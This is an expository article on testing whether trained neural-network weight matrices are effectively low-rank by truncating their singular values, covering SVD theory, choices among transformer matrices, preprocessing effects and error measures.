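# Testing Whether a Trained Weight Matrix Is Effectively Low-Rank by Truncating Its Singular Values

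## What low rank means and why interpretability researchers test for it

The rank of a matrix is the number of independent directions its output can take. Neural networks store most of what they learn in weight matrices, which are tables of numbers adjusted during training. Researchers in mechanistic interpretability, the field that tries to work out how a network computes its answers by studying its internals, often describe such a matrix as "approximately rank k" and then try to explain only k directions. They usually support this description by truncating the matrix, which means splitting it into a sum of simple terms ordered by strength, deleting the weakest terms and measuring how much error this introduces.

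*Low Rank and Sparse Fourier Structure in Recurrent Networks* (2025) contains a typical claim of this kind about a network with 256 hidden units that learned modular addition, which means adding two numbers and keeping the remainder after division by a fixed number. Twelve terms were enough in each of three weight matrices, and 32 in a fourth, for the network to answer every problem correctly. With only the other terms, accuracy fell to 0.885%, which is what guessing would give.

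### Weight matrices and where they sit in a transformer

A weight matrix W with m rows and n columns turns a vector x of n numbers into a vector Wx of m numbers. The map is linear, so doubling the input doubles the output, and the output for a sum of two inputs is the sum of their outputs. The outputs for any n linearly independent inputs therefore determine the output for every input.

Most current language models are transformers, which handle text as tokens (words or pieces of words). An embedding matrix turns each token into a vector. *A Mathematical Framework for Transformer Circuits* (Elhage, Nanda and colleagues, 2021) describes the next stage as a series of blocks along a residual stream. The residual stream is the vector at each token position that every layer reads from and adds to. Each block has an attention layer, which moves information between positions, followed by an MLP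 (multilayer perceptron), which processes each position separately. After the last block, an unembedding matrix turns the stream into a score for every token that could come next.

An attention layer consists of several heads working in parallel, each with query, key, value and output matrices. The product of the query and key matrices, called the QK matrix, determines where the head attends, and the product of the value and output matrices, called the OV matrix, determines what it copies from there. The residual stream of a large model can have tens of thousands of dimensions, while a single head often works in 64 or 128. The MLP has an input matrix and an output matrix with a nonlinear function between them. Many current models use three MLP matrices instead (gate, up-projection and down-projection), which *Understanding Calibration and Truncation Error Propagation in Training-Free Low-Rank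 Compression for LLMs* (2026) describes in full. All of these matrices are candidates for truncation.

### The singular value decomposition

The singular value decomposition (SVD) writes any matrix as a sum:

W = σ₁u₁v₁ᵀ + σ₂u₂v₂ᵀ + σ₃u₃v₃ᵀ + …

The v's are mutually perpendicular unit vectors in the input space, and the u's are mutually perpendicular unit vectors in the output space. The singular values σ are nonnegative and ordered from largest to smallest. Each term multiplies the component of an input x along its v by its σ and outputs the result along its u. The rank of W is the number of nonzero singular values.

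*Six (and a half) intuitions for SVD*, a tutorial by an interpretability researcher, compares these terms to the neurons of an MLP, since a neuron also responds to one input direction and writes one output direction. The tutorial gives the singular terms' lack of nonlinearity and overlap as a reason to expect them to be readable.

The rank-k truncation, W_k, keeps the k strongest terms and drops the others. Two measures of matrix size are commonly used to judge how far W_k is from W. The Frobenius norm is the square root of the sum of the squared entries. Rotating the inputs or outputs leaves it unchanged, so it also equals the square root of the sum of the squared singular values. That sum is called the energy of the matrix. The spectral norm is the largest factor by which the matrix can lengthen any vector, and it equals σ₁. The Frobenius norm of the error W − W_k depends on everything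 the truncation discards, while the spectral norm depends only on the direction in which the error is largest.

### Why truncation is the best approximation

Carl Eckart and Gale Young published the central result in 1936, and Leon Mirsky later extended it to a wider family of norms. The Eckart-Young-Mirsky theorem states that no matrix of rank k or less is closer to W than W_k, in either norm. The distances that remain are:

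- in the spectral norm, σ_(k+1), the first singular value dropped;
- in the Frobenius norm, √(σ²_(k+1) + σ²_(k+2) + …), the root of the sum of the discarded squares.

Tulsiani (2025), in *Mathematical Toolkit*, proves the spectral case by counting dimensions. If W has n-dimensional inputs, any approximation B of rank at most k maps a subspace of at least n − k dimensions to zero. The top k + 1 input directions of W span a subspace of k + 1 dimensions. These dimensions add up to more than n, so the two subspaces share a nonzero vector z. B maps z to zero, while W scales its length by at least σ_(k+1) because z lies in the span of W's top k + 1 input directions. The spectral norm of W − B is therefore at least σ_(k+1), and the spectral norm of W − W_k is exactly σ_(k+1).

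*The Eckart–Young–Mirsky Theorem* (Shiozaki, 2026) proves the Frobenius-norm case in a few lines from Weyl's inequality, which bounds the singular values of a sum of two matrices. If B has rank at most k, the inequality implies that the first singular value of W − B is at least σ_(k+1), the second at least σ_(k+2), and so on. Squaring and adding these bounds shows that the squared error of B is at least σ_(k+1)² + σ_(k+2)² + …, which is the squared error of truncating W to rank k.

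A small example can be worked by hand:

```
    | 3  0  0 |
W = | 4  5  0 |
    | 0  0  1 |
```

The singular values of W are the square roots of the eigenvalues of WᵀW, whose rows are (25, 20, 0), (20, 25, 0) and (0, 0, 1). WᵀW multiplies the vectors (1, 1, 0), (1, −1, 0) and (0, 0, 1) by 45, 5 and 1 respectively. So the singular values are √45 ≈ 6.71, √5 ≈ 2.24 and 1, and those three vectors, scaled to length one, are the input directions. W sends (1, 1, 0) to (3, 9, 0), so the first output direction points along (1, 3, 0). The energy is 45 + 5 + 1 = 51, which equals the sum of the squared entries of W, 9 + 16 + 25 + 1.

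Keeping only the first term gives

```
      | 1.5  1.5  0 |
W_1 = | 4.5  4.5  0 |
      |  0    0   0 |
```

This matrix keeps 45/51, or 88%, of the energy. Its spectral error is 2.24 and its Frobenius error is √(5 + 1) ≈ 2.45. Dividing the Frobenius error by the Frobenius norm of W gives a relative error of 34%. A more obvious rank-1 candidate copies the largest row, (4, 5, 0), and sets the others to zero. Its Frobenius error is larger, at √10 ≈ 3.16, as the theorem requires.

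The truncation W_2 reproduces the upper-left block exactly and loses only the 1 in the lower-right corner. It keeps 98% of the energy, with a relative error of 14%. But W maps the input (0, 0, 1) to itself, while W_2 maps it to zero. If the rest of a network depended on that coordinate, the truncation would remove information the network needed, even though it discards only 2% of the energy.

### Why the exact rank says so little

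Trained matrices almost always have full rank, the highest rank their shape allows. *Singular Bayesian Neural Networks* (2026) includes a proof that a matrix drawn at random from a continuous distribution has full rank with probability one. A matrix has rank r or less only if the determinant of every square block of size r + 1 inside it is exactly zero. Each determinant is a polynomial in the entries, and a polynomial that is not zero everywhere is zero only on a set of no volume. *Analytic Insights into Structure and Rank of Neural Network Hessian Maps* (2021) applies the same reasoning to networks before training. Training then adds many small updates, and ordinary training has no step that would bring all those determinants to exactly zero. In the example above, shrinking the corner entry to a billionth would leave the rank at 3.

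Products of matrices are the exception, because their rank cannot exceed the smallest dimension of any factor. The OV matrix of a 64-dimensional attention head therefore has rank at most 64, however wide the residual stream is. The architecture sets this limit before any training.

Whether a matrix counts as approximately low-rank depends on the tolerance, the measure and the purpose. *Six (and a half) intuitions for SVD* plots the singular values of a 1024-by-768 matrix from a transformer. The matrix has rank 768, but the tutorial calls it "approximately singular" after far fewer terms, because the first singular values dominate the plot. *SMoA* (2026) instead counts the singular values above a small threshold, and describes pretrained transformer matrices as close to full rank, with a long tail and no sudden drop. Both descriptions could fit the same matrix. Single-number summaries such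 as effective rank and stable rank weigh the tail in other ways.

One reason to expect some concentration is weight decay, a standard part of training that shrinks every weight slightly at each step. Han, Bordt and colleagues (2026), in *Weight Decay Improves Language Model Plasticity*, give 0.1 as the usual setting for language models; the shrinkage per step is that number times the learning rate. Decay alone does not lower the rank because, as Andriianov, Veprikov and Beznosikov (2026) point out in *Spectral Weight Decay*, it multiplies all singular values by the same factor, which leaves the relative error of every truncation unchanged. The effect comes from decay together with the updates. *SGD and Weight Decay Secretly Minimize the Rank of Your Neural Network* (2022) proves that each update from a small batch of examples has limited rank and that decay makes old updates fade exponentially,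 so the matrix is close to a sum of recent, limited-rank updates. The resulting limit on rank grows with the batch size and the number of steps, so for large batches it can exceed the size of the matrix and place no restriction on its rank.

### Three claims under one phrase

A researcher who calls a matrix approximately rank k may mean that it is close to a rank-k matrix, that the network still works when a rank-k matrix replaces it, or that the k directions kept are meaningful. People often conflate these claims, but evidence for one is only weak evidence for the others.

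How close W_k is to W can be computed from W alone. For any input of length one, replacing W by W_k changes the output of that matrix by at most σ_(k+1). This bound does not cover how the change affects the later layers.

Researchers run the network to find out whether it still works after truncation. Sharma, Ash and Misra (2023), in *The Truth is in There*, did this with language models, replacing one chosen matrix with its truncation and observing how the model's behaviour changed. A truncated matrix can be close to the original even when the network no longer works. *Global Low-Rank, Local Full-Rank* (2026) reports an experiment that truncated the weight changes from training, the final weights minus the initial ones, in all the matrices of a network's trunk. At rank 50 the truncations kept about 88% of the energy, the same share as W_1 in the example, but the network performed at chance.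 It began to recover only at around rank 80 to 100. A network can also keep working when the truncated matrix is not close to the original. If every input to the 3-by-3 matrix were a multiple of (1, 1, 0), W_1 would give exactly the same outputs as W despite its 34% relative error.

The result also depends on what counts as a truncated matrix that still "works." Mehendale and Chopra (2026), in *Subspace Crystallization in Grokking*, truncated the first-layer matrix of a small network trained on modular addition, after it had learned to answer correctly. Keeping about 65 of the 128 directions preserved 99% of the network's test accuracy, but keeping its outputs within 10% of their original values took about 122. Accuracy depends only on which output is largest, so the outputs can shift considerably without changing it. Truncation may also affect the network's internal vectors. When Kalvakolanu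 (2026), in *Linear Algebra Foundations of Efficient Attention*, cut the attention matrices of GPT-2, an older language model, to an eighth of their rank, the vectors at different token positions became more alike.

If the second claim holds, a researcher can leave the deleted directions out of an explanation of the behaviour tested. Truncation can also save storage. Andriianov and colleagues note that storing the two factors of a rank-k matrix takes k(m + n) numbers, while the full m-by-n matrix takes mn. For a 1024-by-768 matrix cut to rank 64, that is 114,688 numbers instead of 786,432.

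Interpretability researchers most want the third claim to hold, since it would let them replace a table of numbers with a short list of what the matrix responds to and what it writes. One attention head's OV matrix has about 2.5 billion entries when written out over a vocabulary of 50,000 tokens, and Elhage and colleagues were optimistic that the right matrix decomposition could summarise it. *From Weights to Concepts* (2026) is a recent attempt on the image half of CLIP, a model that relates images to text. It takes the SVD of a head's OV matrix and describes each singular vector as a combination of a few human-readable concepts, without running any images through the model.

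Superposition is the main obstacle to recovering features with the SVD. A feature is a property of the input that the network represents, usually as a direction. *Toy Models of Superposition* (Elhage, Hume et al., 2022) showed that small networks can store more features than they have dimensions by using directions that are only nearly perpendicular. In one of its examples, five features share two dimensions. The SVD cannot recover those five features individually, because it always returns perpendicular directions and never more of them than the matrix has dimensions. A matrix of rank exactly 2 can therefore still represent five features.

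### The steps of the test

A full test takes the claims in turn, since the later ones rest on choices made for the earlier ones.

1. Choose the matrix: a single weight matrix, a product such as QK or OV, or the weight change.
2. Compute its SVD and the error of W_k for each k.
3. Choose a cutoff k, and compare the singular values with those of random matrices of the same shape. This completes the case for closeness.
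4. Put W_k into the network and run it on the inputs the network is meant to handle, comparing outputs as well as accuracy.
5. Examine the deleted part for anything the chosen inputs did not call on.
6. Interpret the k input and output directions that remain, and check the interpretation against the network's behaviour.

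## Choosing the matrix to decompose

Each computation in a transformer involves several matrices, and truncation can give a different result for each one. For example, one factor of a head's QK matrix can look almost rank 1 when the QK matrix itself does not. The singular values also depend on routine software settings and on whether one decomposes the final weights or the weight change.

### Factors and products

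An attention head computes a query W_Q x from the vector x at one position and a key W_K y from the vector y at another. Their dot product is the score that decides how much the first position attends to the second. Up to a constant, the score is

xᵀ W_Qᵀ W_K y

so W_Q and W_K matter only through the product W_Qᵀ W_K, the QK matrix. Take any invertible matrix A of the head's size, replace W_Q by A W_Q and replace W_K by (Aᵀ)⁻¹ W_K. The new product is

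(A W_Q)ᵀ (Aᵀ)⁻¹ W_K = W_Qᵀ Aᵀ (Aᵀ)⁻¹ W_K = W_Qᵀ W_K

and nothing has changed. *Architecture Before the Formula* (2026) extends this to heads with biases (constants added to the query and key): if A acts on the biases in the same way, every score and every later output stays the same.

Multiplying W_Q by an invertible matrix A can give it any positive singular values. If W_Q has the SVD UΣVᵀ and A = DΣ⁻¹Uᵀ, where D is a diagonal matrix of positive numbers, then A W_Q = DVᵀ, whose singular values are the diagonal entries of D. Only the span of V, the set of residual-stream directions the queries depend on, is the same for every choice of A.

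Suppose a head has two dimensions, the residual stream has three, and W_Q and W_K both have the rows (1, 0, 0) and (0, 1, 0). The QK matrix has singular values 1, 1 and 0, so its rank-1 truncation keeps half the energy. Now let A multiply the first coordinate by 10. The singular values of W_Q become 10 and 1, those of W_K become 1 and 0.1, and a rank-1 truncation of either factor keeps 99% of its energy. But the truncated W_Q keeps only the first coordinate and the truncated W_K only the second, so their product is zero.

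Training produces one particular pair of factors, and weight decay tends to favour pairs of similar size, so the spectrum of a trained W_Q is only partly arbitrary. The mildest change that preserves the product of the factors is to multiply W_Q by a number c and W_K by 1/c, as *Same Function, Different Gradients* (2026) describes. This changes the size of the gradients but scales all the singular values of a factor equally, so the relative error of every truncation stays the same.

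The OV matrix W_O W_V also stays the same if W_V is replaced with A W_V and W_O with W_O A⁻¹. TransformerLens, a software library that interpretability researchers use to load and study language models, has an optional function that makes this kind of change. *transformer_lens.weight_processing module* explains that the function takes the SVD of the OV matrix and moves all the singular values into W_V, so that those of W_O all equal 1. The function also divides the singular values of the QK matrix evenly between W_Q and W_K. After this step, W_O looks as far from low-rank as a matrix can, although the head computes exactly what it did before.

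For attention, the product is the better choice. In grouped-query attention, several query heads share one key matrix and one value matrix, but each head still has its own QK and OV products. Truncating the shared value matrix would alter every head in the group. *GaugeQuant* (2026), which searches for rotations that make a model easier to store in fewer bits, has to apply one rotation to the whole group for the same reason.

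MLP matrices have no such product, because a nonlinear function separates them, but some of the freedom remains. *Same Function, Different Gradients* notes that in the three-matrix MLPs of many current models, one can multiply any row of the up-projection by a number and divide the matching column of the down-projection by it. This changes both spectra but leaves the output the same. Scaling every row of the up-projection to length one removes the ambiguity, but this is only a convention, and a different one would give a different spectrum.

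The order of the factors also matters. AB and BA have the same nonzero eigenvalues, but their singular values generally differ. Elhage and colleagues got this wrong when they measured how strongly one head's output feeds into another's queries and keys. To save time, their code reordered long products, which preserves the nonzero eigenvalues, but then computed the Frobenius norm, which depends on singular values. The corrected diagram showed more interaction between heads than the original, including two heads that also relied on a head that attends to the last several tokens.

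### The ceiling set by the architecture

GPT-2 medium has 64-dimensional heads and a 1,024-dimensional residual stream, so the rank limit on products means that at least 960 of the 1,024 singular values of a head's OV matrix are zero. A plot of the singular values drops sharply after the 64th. An untrained head has the same drop, so finding it in a trained head reveals nothing about what the head learned.

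Rounding turns the zero singular values into tiny positive numbers, roughly a ten-millionth of the largest singular value in 32-bit arithmetic. On a logarithmic axis, the drop to these numbers takes up most of the plot's height. For example, if the true nonzero singular values run from 10 down to 0.6 and the rounding errors are near 0.000001, the true values occupy about a sixth of the height and look almost flat.

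In a study that translated GPT-2 medium's singular vectors into vocabulary tokens, the first plot of an attention head's singular values misled one reader, who concluded that nearly all of them were about 10 or about 0. That would make the head close to a plain projection onto 64 dimensions. When the researchers cut the plot off at 64, it showed the values falling roughly exponentially, to about 0.6. A linear axis would also have shown the decline, but it makes the small values hard to compare.

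Computing the SVDs of the two factors first avoids the tail of rounding errors, because it reduces the calculation to a 64-by-64 matrix with the same nonzero singular values as the full product. It also makes the matrices smaller. For a model with a 16,384-dimensional residual stream and 128-dimensional heads, two SVDs of thin matrices and one of a matrix with about 16,000 entries replace the SVD of a matrix with 268 million entries.

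The number of directions an attention head uses should be expressed as a percentage of the matrix's maximum possible rank, because that shows how much of its capacity the head uses. If the matrix is 1,024 wide but its rank can be at most 64, fifty directions are 78% of the maximum rank, even though they are only 5% of the width.

Stacking the heads removes the per-head limit on rank. The output matrix of a whole attention layer in GPT-2 medium consists of 16 blocks, one per head, and can reach rank 1,024. A much lower rank would be a real finding, because it would mean that the heads write to overlapping directions. Mehendale and Chopra stack the heads this way in their small transformer. However, the stacked matrix is still arbitrary in the same way as its blocks, because each block can absorb its own A⁻¹.

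One can also extend the product to the vocabulary by multiplying the OV matrix by the embedding on one side and the unembedding on the other. The rank is still at most 64, but the singular values change because the embedding and unembedding stretch some directions more than others. The best rank-k approximation now minimises error in the token scores instead of error in the residual stream, so a result for one matrix does not carry over to the other.

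### Rotary position embeddings

In many current models, a head has no single QK matrix. Rotary position embeddings group the coordinates of each query and key into pairs and rotate every pair by an angle proportional to the token's position, at a different speed for each pair. *The Linear Representation Hypothesis Needs a Group Action* (2026) derives the resulting score for a query at position t and a key at position s:

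xᵀ W_Qᵀ R(s − t) W_K y

where R(s − t) is the rotation for the distance between the two tokens. There is a different matrix for every distance, each with rank at most the head dimension.

The spectra can differ a great deal. Let a head have a single pair of coordinates, and let W_Q and W_K both be the 2-by-2 matrix that multiplies the first coordinate by 3 and leaves the second alone. At distance zero the product has singular values 9 and 1, and rank 1 keeps 99% of the energy. At a distance that turns the pair by a quarter circle, the product becomes

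```
| 0  −3 |
| 3   0 |
```

with singular values 3 and 3, and rank 1 keeps only half. A researcher who computes W_Qᵀ W_K and ignores the rotation has measured the case where a token attends to itself. Results for such models should give the distance, and preferably cover several.

The rotation restricts how W_Q and W_K can change, because A must now commute with every rotation. *Functional Equivalence in Attention* (2026) proves that this leaves one rotation and one scaling for each pair of rows, which gives 64 adjustable numbers for a 64-dimensional head, compared with 4,096 for an unrestricted A. The spectrum of W_Q alone is still unreliable, because multiplying a pair of its rows by 10 and dividing the matching rows of W_K by 10 changes the spectrum but not the attention scores. The value and output matrices can change as freely as before, since the rotation is not applied to them.

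Measures unaffected by this leftover freedom can still be informative. *A Geometric Invariant of Attention Predicts Head Specialization from Weights Alone* (Bento, 2026) derives a number ρ, unaffected by any of these changes, for how far a head's weights allow it to respond to position. Computing ρ required running no text through the models. In four models of 135 million to 7 billion parameters, ρ had rank correlations between −0.55 and −0.74 with whether a head behaved as an induction head, which finds an earlier occurrence of the current token and copies what followed.

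### Preprocessing

Most transformers normalise the residual stream vector before passing it to an attention or MLP layer. Layer normalisation subtracts the mean of the coordinates, divides by their standard deviation, multiplies each coordinate by a learned gain and adds a learned bias. The gains can be folded into the next weight matrix, W, by multiplying each column of W by the gain for its coordinate. Folding changes the singular values of W but not the network's function. If W is the 2-by-2 identity matrix and the gains are 5 and 1, a rank-1 truncation keeps 50% of the energy of the unfolded matrix and 96% of the energy of the folded one.

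The matrix with the normalisation gains folded in is the better one to decompose, for the same reason as the QK product. Doubling a gain and halving the matching column in every matrix it feeds leaves the network unchanged, so the unfolded spectrum depends on an arbitrary division between gains and weights. In the supplement to *From Weights to Concepts*, Gentile (2026) folds the normalisation into the attention weights before isolating each head's OV matrix. The division by the standard deviation cannot be folded into the weights because the divisor depends on the input, but it scales all directions equally for a given token, so it does not favour one singular direction over another.

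Layer normalisation subtracts the mean, so adding the same number to every coordinate of the residual stream does not affect later layers. Centring can therefore remove the component along the all-ones vector from every matrix that writes to the stream. If a matrix writes a large shared offset, centring removes one of its largest singular values, whereas truncating the uncentred matrix would use one of the k retained directions to preserve that offset. Many newer models use RMS normalisation, which does not subtract the mean, so the all-ones direction carries information like any other. The TransformerLens documentation specifies that centring should be off for these models.

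The same library subtracts the average row from the unembedding matrix. This shifts every token's score by the same amount, so the predicted probabilities stay the same, but it too changes the singular values.

Biases need separate treatment because the SVD applies to linear maps and a bias is a constant. Attention weights sum to one, so the value bias contributes a fixed vector to the head's output, and one can add that vector to the layer's output bias and leave the OV matrix unchanged. The query and key biases multiply each other and the inputs. *Beyond Components* (Ahmad, Joshi and Modi, 2025) adds a coordinate that always equals 1 to the input, enlarges the QK matrix by one row and one column to hold the bias terms, and decomposes the enlarged matrix. TransformerLens takes the same approach when it refactors a head with biases.

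The enlarged matrix can contain energy with no effect on attention. Multiplying out the score gives four terms:

xᵀW_QᵀW_K y + b_QᵀW_K y + xᵀW_Qᵀb_K + b_Qᵀb_K

The last two terms do not depend on y, the vector the head might attend to. They cancel in the softmax that turns scores into attention weights, because adding the same amount to all the scores for one query leaves its weights unchanged. Without rotary embeddings, the key bias b_K therefore has no effect on the attention weights, but a large b_K can still produce a large singular value. Setting b_K to zero before the SVD avoids this. With rotary embeddings, the third term varies with the distance between tokens, so the key bias has to stay.

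Ahmad and colleagues enlarge the OV matrix as well, giving each head an equal share of the layer's output bias. Any other split with the same total would change the heads' spectra without changing the layer's output, so someone comparing heads would do better to leave the bias out.

Software defaults can therefore affect the result. Version 2 of TransformerLens folded the normalisation and centred the weights whenever it loaded a model. According to TransformerLens' migration guide, the recommended way to load a model in version 3 leaves the weights raw unless the user requests the processing. The same analysis of GPT-2 can produce different singular values after an upgrade. TransformerLens' *TransformerBridge Compatibility Mode* lists what each setting changes and notes that the processing overwrites the weights, so users must reload the model to recover the raw ones.

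TransformerLens' *transformer_lens.SVDInterpreter*, a tool for extracting singular vectors, comes with warnings that numerical instability can make results differ between devices and that the library's default settings do not reproduce the original GPT-2 study very well. The singular values are stable because, by Weyl's inequality, a small rounding error changes each one by at most the error's spectral norm. The singular vectors are less stable, since each pair u and v can switch sign together, and a tiny error can mix the vectors of two nearly equal singular values. These changes might affect an interpretation of individual vectors, but they barely change the truncated matrix W_k unless the cutoff falls between two such values.

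### The final weights or the weight change

A trained weight matrix is the sum of its random initial weights and the change ΔW made by training. Decomposing ΔW seems the natural way to isolate what the network learned, and fine-tuning methods such as LoRA assume that a low-rank ΔW is enough. Yongzhong Xu's *Global Low-Rank, Local Full-Rank* is the most detailed study of this choice in small networks, and its results look like strong evidence against low rank.

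Xu trained transformers on three tasks at once: addition, multiplication and the sum of two squares, all modulo 97. The tasks shared the trunk of the network but had separate output layers. Xu used half of the 9,409 possible input pairs for training and the rest for testing. Combining three model sizes, from 315,000 to 2.2 million parameters, with five strengths of weight decay gave 15 conditions. All 15 networks grokked (they memorised the training examples first and learned to answer new ones only much later), and all reached a final test accuracy above 97%.

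For each trunk matrix, Xu computed the SVD of ΔW. Reaching 90% of the energy took 50–52% of the directions on average in the two smaller models and 44–50% in the largest, and reaching 99% took 77–80%. Xu then truncated every trunk matrix's ΔW to the same rank, added the initial weights back and ran the network, leaving the embeddings and output layers as trained. This is the experiment in which networks that kept about 88% of the energy, at rank 50, still answered at the chance rate of about 1%, and recovered only from around rank 80. (The 88% is probably a little high. Each direction holds no more energy than the one before it, so a matrix that reaches 90% at direction 65 and 99% at direction 102 can hold at most about 86% at direction 50. The published shares are averages over matrices, which may account for the gap.)

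The picture at rank 64 varies more than that summary suggests:

| Weight decay | 315,000 parameters | 580,000 parameters | 2.2 million parameters |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 67% | 87% | 74% |
| 0.2 | 61% | 66% | 75% |
| 0.3 | 22% | 38% | 70% |
| 0.5 | 21% | 29% | 19% |
| 1.0 | 3.5% | 3.3% | 8.2% |

Rank 64 is half the full rank in the two smaller models and a quarter in the largest. The near-total failure occurred in the networks trained with strong weight decay, while those trained with weak weight decay kept much of their accuracy. The output layers were far easier to compress. Truncating them to rank 64 while leaving the trunk intact kept accuracy above 99% in every condition.

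Xu also tried a joint decomposition. He flattened the weight change of each matrix into one long row and took the SVD of all the rows together. Keeping half of the resulting directions gave 1% to 11% accuracy.

Decomposing the training run did work. Xu saved the weights at many points during training, subtracted the initial weights and found the main directions along which the whole set of parameters had moved. Projecting the final weight change onto three of these directions gave 57–99% accuracy, and projecting it onto five gave 93–99%. Depending on the condition, two to six directions were enough to recover 95% of the original accuracy on all three tasks. Xu concludes that learning follows a few coordinated directions across all the matrices while each matrix remains effectively full-rank.

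The contrast is weaker than it sounds because singular directions and training directions are different kinds of direction. A singular direction of a 128-by-128 matrix consists of 256 numbers and a singular value. A training direction assigns a number to every parameter in the trunk, so one training direction can contain full-rank matrices. The late checkpoints also resemble the final network, so it is less surprising that directions computed from them reproduce it.

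The failure of the truncated ΔW may have a simpler cause than a full-rank solution. This is an inference from the published settings, and Xu did not test it. Each training step multiplies the weights by 1 − ηλ, where η is the learning rate and λ the weight decay, and then adds an update. After T steps,

W_final = (1 − ηλ)ᵀ W_init + L

where the superscript is the number of steps and L collects everything the updates added, after decay. With a learning rate of 0.001 and a decay of 1.0, the smallest model grokked after about 25,000 steps, by which time the factor in front of W_init was about e⁻²⁵. At a decay of 0.1 it took about 157,000 steps and the factor was about e⁻¹⁶. In both cases nothing of the initial weights remained, so W_final was simply L, and

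ΔW ≈ L − W_init.

When training has removed the initial noise from the weights, the weight change ΔW contains the whole random initial matrix W_init with a minus sign. Adding W_init back to the complete ΔW cancels this term exactly. If ΔW is truncated first, part of the term is missing, so some of the initial noise returns to the network.

The truncation error relative to the final matrix depends on the size of L. If L and W_init are nearly perpendicular when treated as vectors, the energy of ΔW is approximately the sum of their energies. When L and W_init have equal energy, discarding 12% of the energy of ΔW causes an error with about 24% of the energy of the final matrix. When L has only a quarter of the energy of W_init, the same truncation causes an error with about 60% of the final matrix's energy, or a relative error of about 77% in norm, so the share of ΔW's energy discarded would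 badly understate the error.

The explanation accounts for several of Xu's results. A square random matrix needs about 51% of its directions to capture 90% of its energy, almost exactly what Xu measured. The shape of the spectrum hardly changed with weight decay, as expected if the initial noise supplied much of it. The training directions succeeded because removing W_init is a full-rank change within each matrix but a single direction in the space of all parameters, so a projection can keep it whole.

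The results in the table get worse at higher weight decay. Stronger decay usually keeps the learned weights smaller, and a smaller L makes the same leftover noise relatively larger, which would produce this trend. Confirming this explanation requires the norms of L and W_init in each condition. More complete erasure of the initial weights cannot be the reason, because decay had erased them at both ends of the range. Xu interprets the trend as a sign that stronger decay makes the network depend more on the small singular directions.

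Truncation might also fail simply because these networks tolerate little error of any kind, whatever the initial weights contribute. *The Geometry of Multi-Task Grokking* (Xu, 2026) reports that scaling the weights of similar networks by just 5% ruined their performance. The explanation based on initial weights is hard to test by switching weight decay off, because the networks in that paper trained without it never generalised. In the two-task networks that did generalise, ηλT was between 8 and 13 when they grokked addition, at every decay strength, so less than a thousandth of the initial weights was left by then.

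Studies of the final weights, by contrast, have found low-rank structure. *From the Loss Landscape to Diverse Feature Learning in Neural Networks* (2026) finds that the weights of a modular-addition transformer become low-rank as it groks. Mehendale and Chopra needed only 8 to 13 directions per matrix in their modular-addition transformer, trained with the same learning rate as Xu's networks and a weight decay of 1.0. Factors other than the use of ΔW may explain part of the difference. Xu truncated all the trunk matrices at once, so errors could build up from layer to layer, and the networks had two or four layers where Mehendale and Chopra's had one. Xu's networks also learned three tasks. If each task required its own 13 directions, the total would be 39, still well short of 80, but the number required for three tasks may not be the sum of the numbers for each.

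The direct test would be to truncate W_final in Xu's networks, at the same ranks and in all the trunk matrices together. If accuracy recovered at a much lower rank than with ΔW, the initial noise would be the main cause. If it did not, Xu's conclusion about individual matrices would be better supported.

For other networks, the choice of matrix depends on the product ηλT, with the sum of the learning rates over all steps replacing ηT if the rate varied. When the product is well above 1, little of the initial weights remains, and W_final is the cleaner choice. In fine-tuning, the product is usually far below 1. With a learning rate of 0.00001, a decay of 0.1 and 10,000 steps, it is 0.01, and about 99% of the initial weights survive in the final matrix. In that case ΔW isolates what fine-tuning added, while the SVD of W_final would mostly describe the model before fine-tuning. For intermediate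 values, one can subtract only the surviving part of the initial weights and decompose L, if the initial weights were saved.

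## Measuring the truncation error and the effective rank

A researcher can use the SVD to measure a truncation by its relative error, its relative spectral error or the share of energy it keeps. The same truncation can look nearly perfect by one of these measures and poor by another. Many papers choose no cutoff and instead summarize all the singular values in one number. They often call this number the "effective rank", a term used for at least four different formulas.

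### Average error and worst-case error

The relative error of W_k is the Frobenius norm of the discarded part divided by the Frobenius norm of W:

relative error = √[(σ²_(k+1) + σ²_(k+2) + …) / (σ²_1 + σ²_2 + …)]

The relative spectral error uses the spectral norm in both places:

relative spectral error = σ_(k+1) / σ_1

The share of energy kept follows from the relative error:

energy kept = (σ²_1 + … + σ²_k) / (σ²_1 + σ²_2 + …) = 1 − (relative error)²

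If the inputs have no preferred direction, the relative error is the root-mean-square error in the output divided by the root-mean-square output. For such inputs, the components along the input directions v are uncorrelated and have equal mean squares, taken here to be 1. Each singular term then adds σ² to the mean squared length of the output, so the total is the energy of W, as Li (2026) also finds in *An Isotropy-Preserving Spectral Cap for Muon*. Likewise, the mean squared error is the energy of W − W_k. Real inputs favour some directions, so the error on real text can be larger or smaller.

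The relative spectral error is the largest error that truncation can cause for any input of a given length, divided by the largest output that the original matrix can produce from an input of that length. Different inputs reach these two maxima, so an input's error can be large relative to its own output even when the ratio is small. Truncation to rank k removes the entire output for an input along v_(k+1). In the 3-by-3 example, W_2 has a relative spectral error of 15%, but it maps (0, 0, 1) to zero.

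The survey *Randomized Numerical Linear Algebra* (2020) uses the spectral norm almost throughout. It warns that when a matrix is one strong term plus noise, the zero matrix can be almost as close to it in the Frobenius norm as the strong term is. For instance, take a 1,000-by-1,000 matrix made of one term with singular value 10 and independent random entries with variance 1/1,000. The squared Frobenius norm of the noise is about ten times that of the strong term, so the rank-1 truncation has a relative Frobenius error of about 95%, compared with 100% for the zero matrix. But the largest singular value of the noise is only about 2, so the relative spectral error is about 20%. The spectral error is therefore more useful for finding the strong term, while the Frobenius error matters more when the truncation will replace the matrix.

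### Converting energy into error

Because energy is a sum of squares, percentages of it sound better than the errors they imply:

| Energy kept | Relative error |
|---|---|
| 50% | 71% |
| 75% | 50% |
| 90% | 32% |
| 95% | 22% |
| 99% | 10% |
| 99.9% | 3.2% |
| 99.99% | 1% |
| 99.997% | 0.55% |

A truncation that keeps 90% of the energy has a typical output error of almost a third, and one that keeps 99% still has an error of 10%. Halving the error requires cutting the discarded energy to a quarter, so a truncation with a 1% error can discard only a hundredth as much energy as one that keeps 99%. Yongzhong Xu's failed truncations kept 88% of the energy, which corresponds to a relative error of about 35%.

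### Single-number summaries

Four summaries are in common use:

- The stable rank is the energy divided by the square of the largest singular value, Σσ² / σ₁².
- The participation ratio is (Σσ²)² / Σσ⁴.
- The effective rank, which Roy and Vetterli, in *The Effective Rank* (2007), introduced for signal processing, is exp(−Σ pᵢ log pᵢ), where pᵢ is σᵢ divided by the sum of all the singular values.
- The energy cutoff is the smallest k that keeps a chosen share of the energy, usually 90% or 99%.

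If r singular values are equal and the rest are zero, the stable rank, participation ratio and effective rank all equal r. They differ when the nonzero singular values are unequal.

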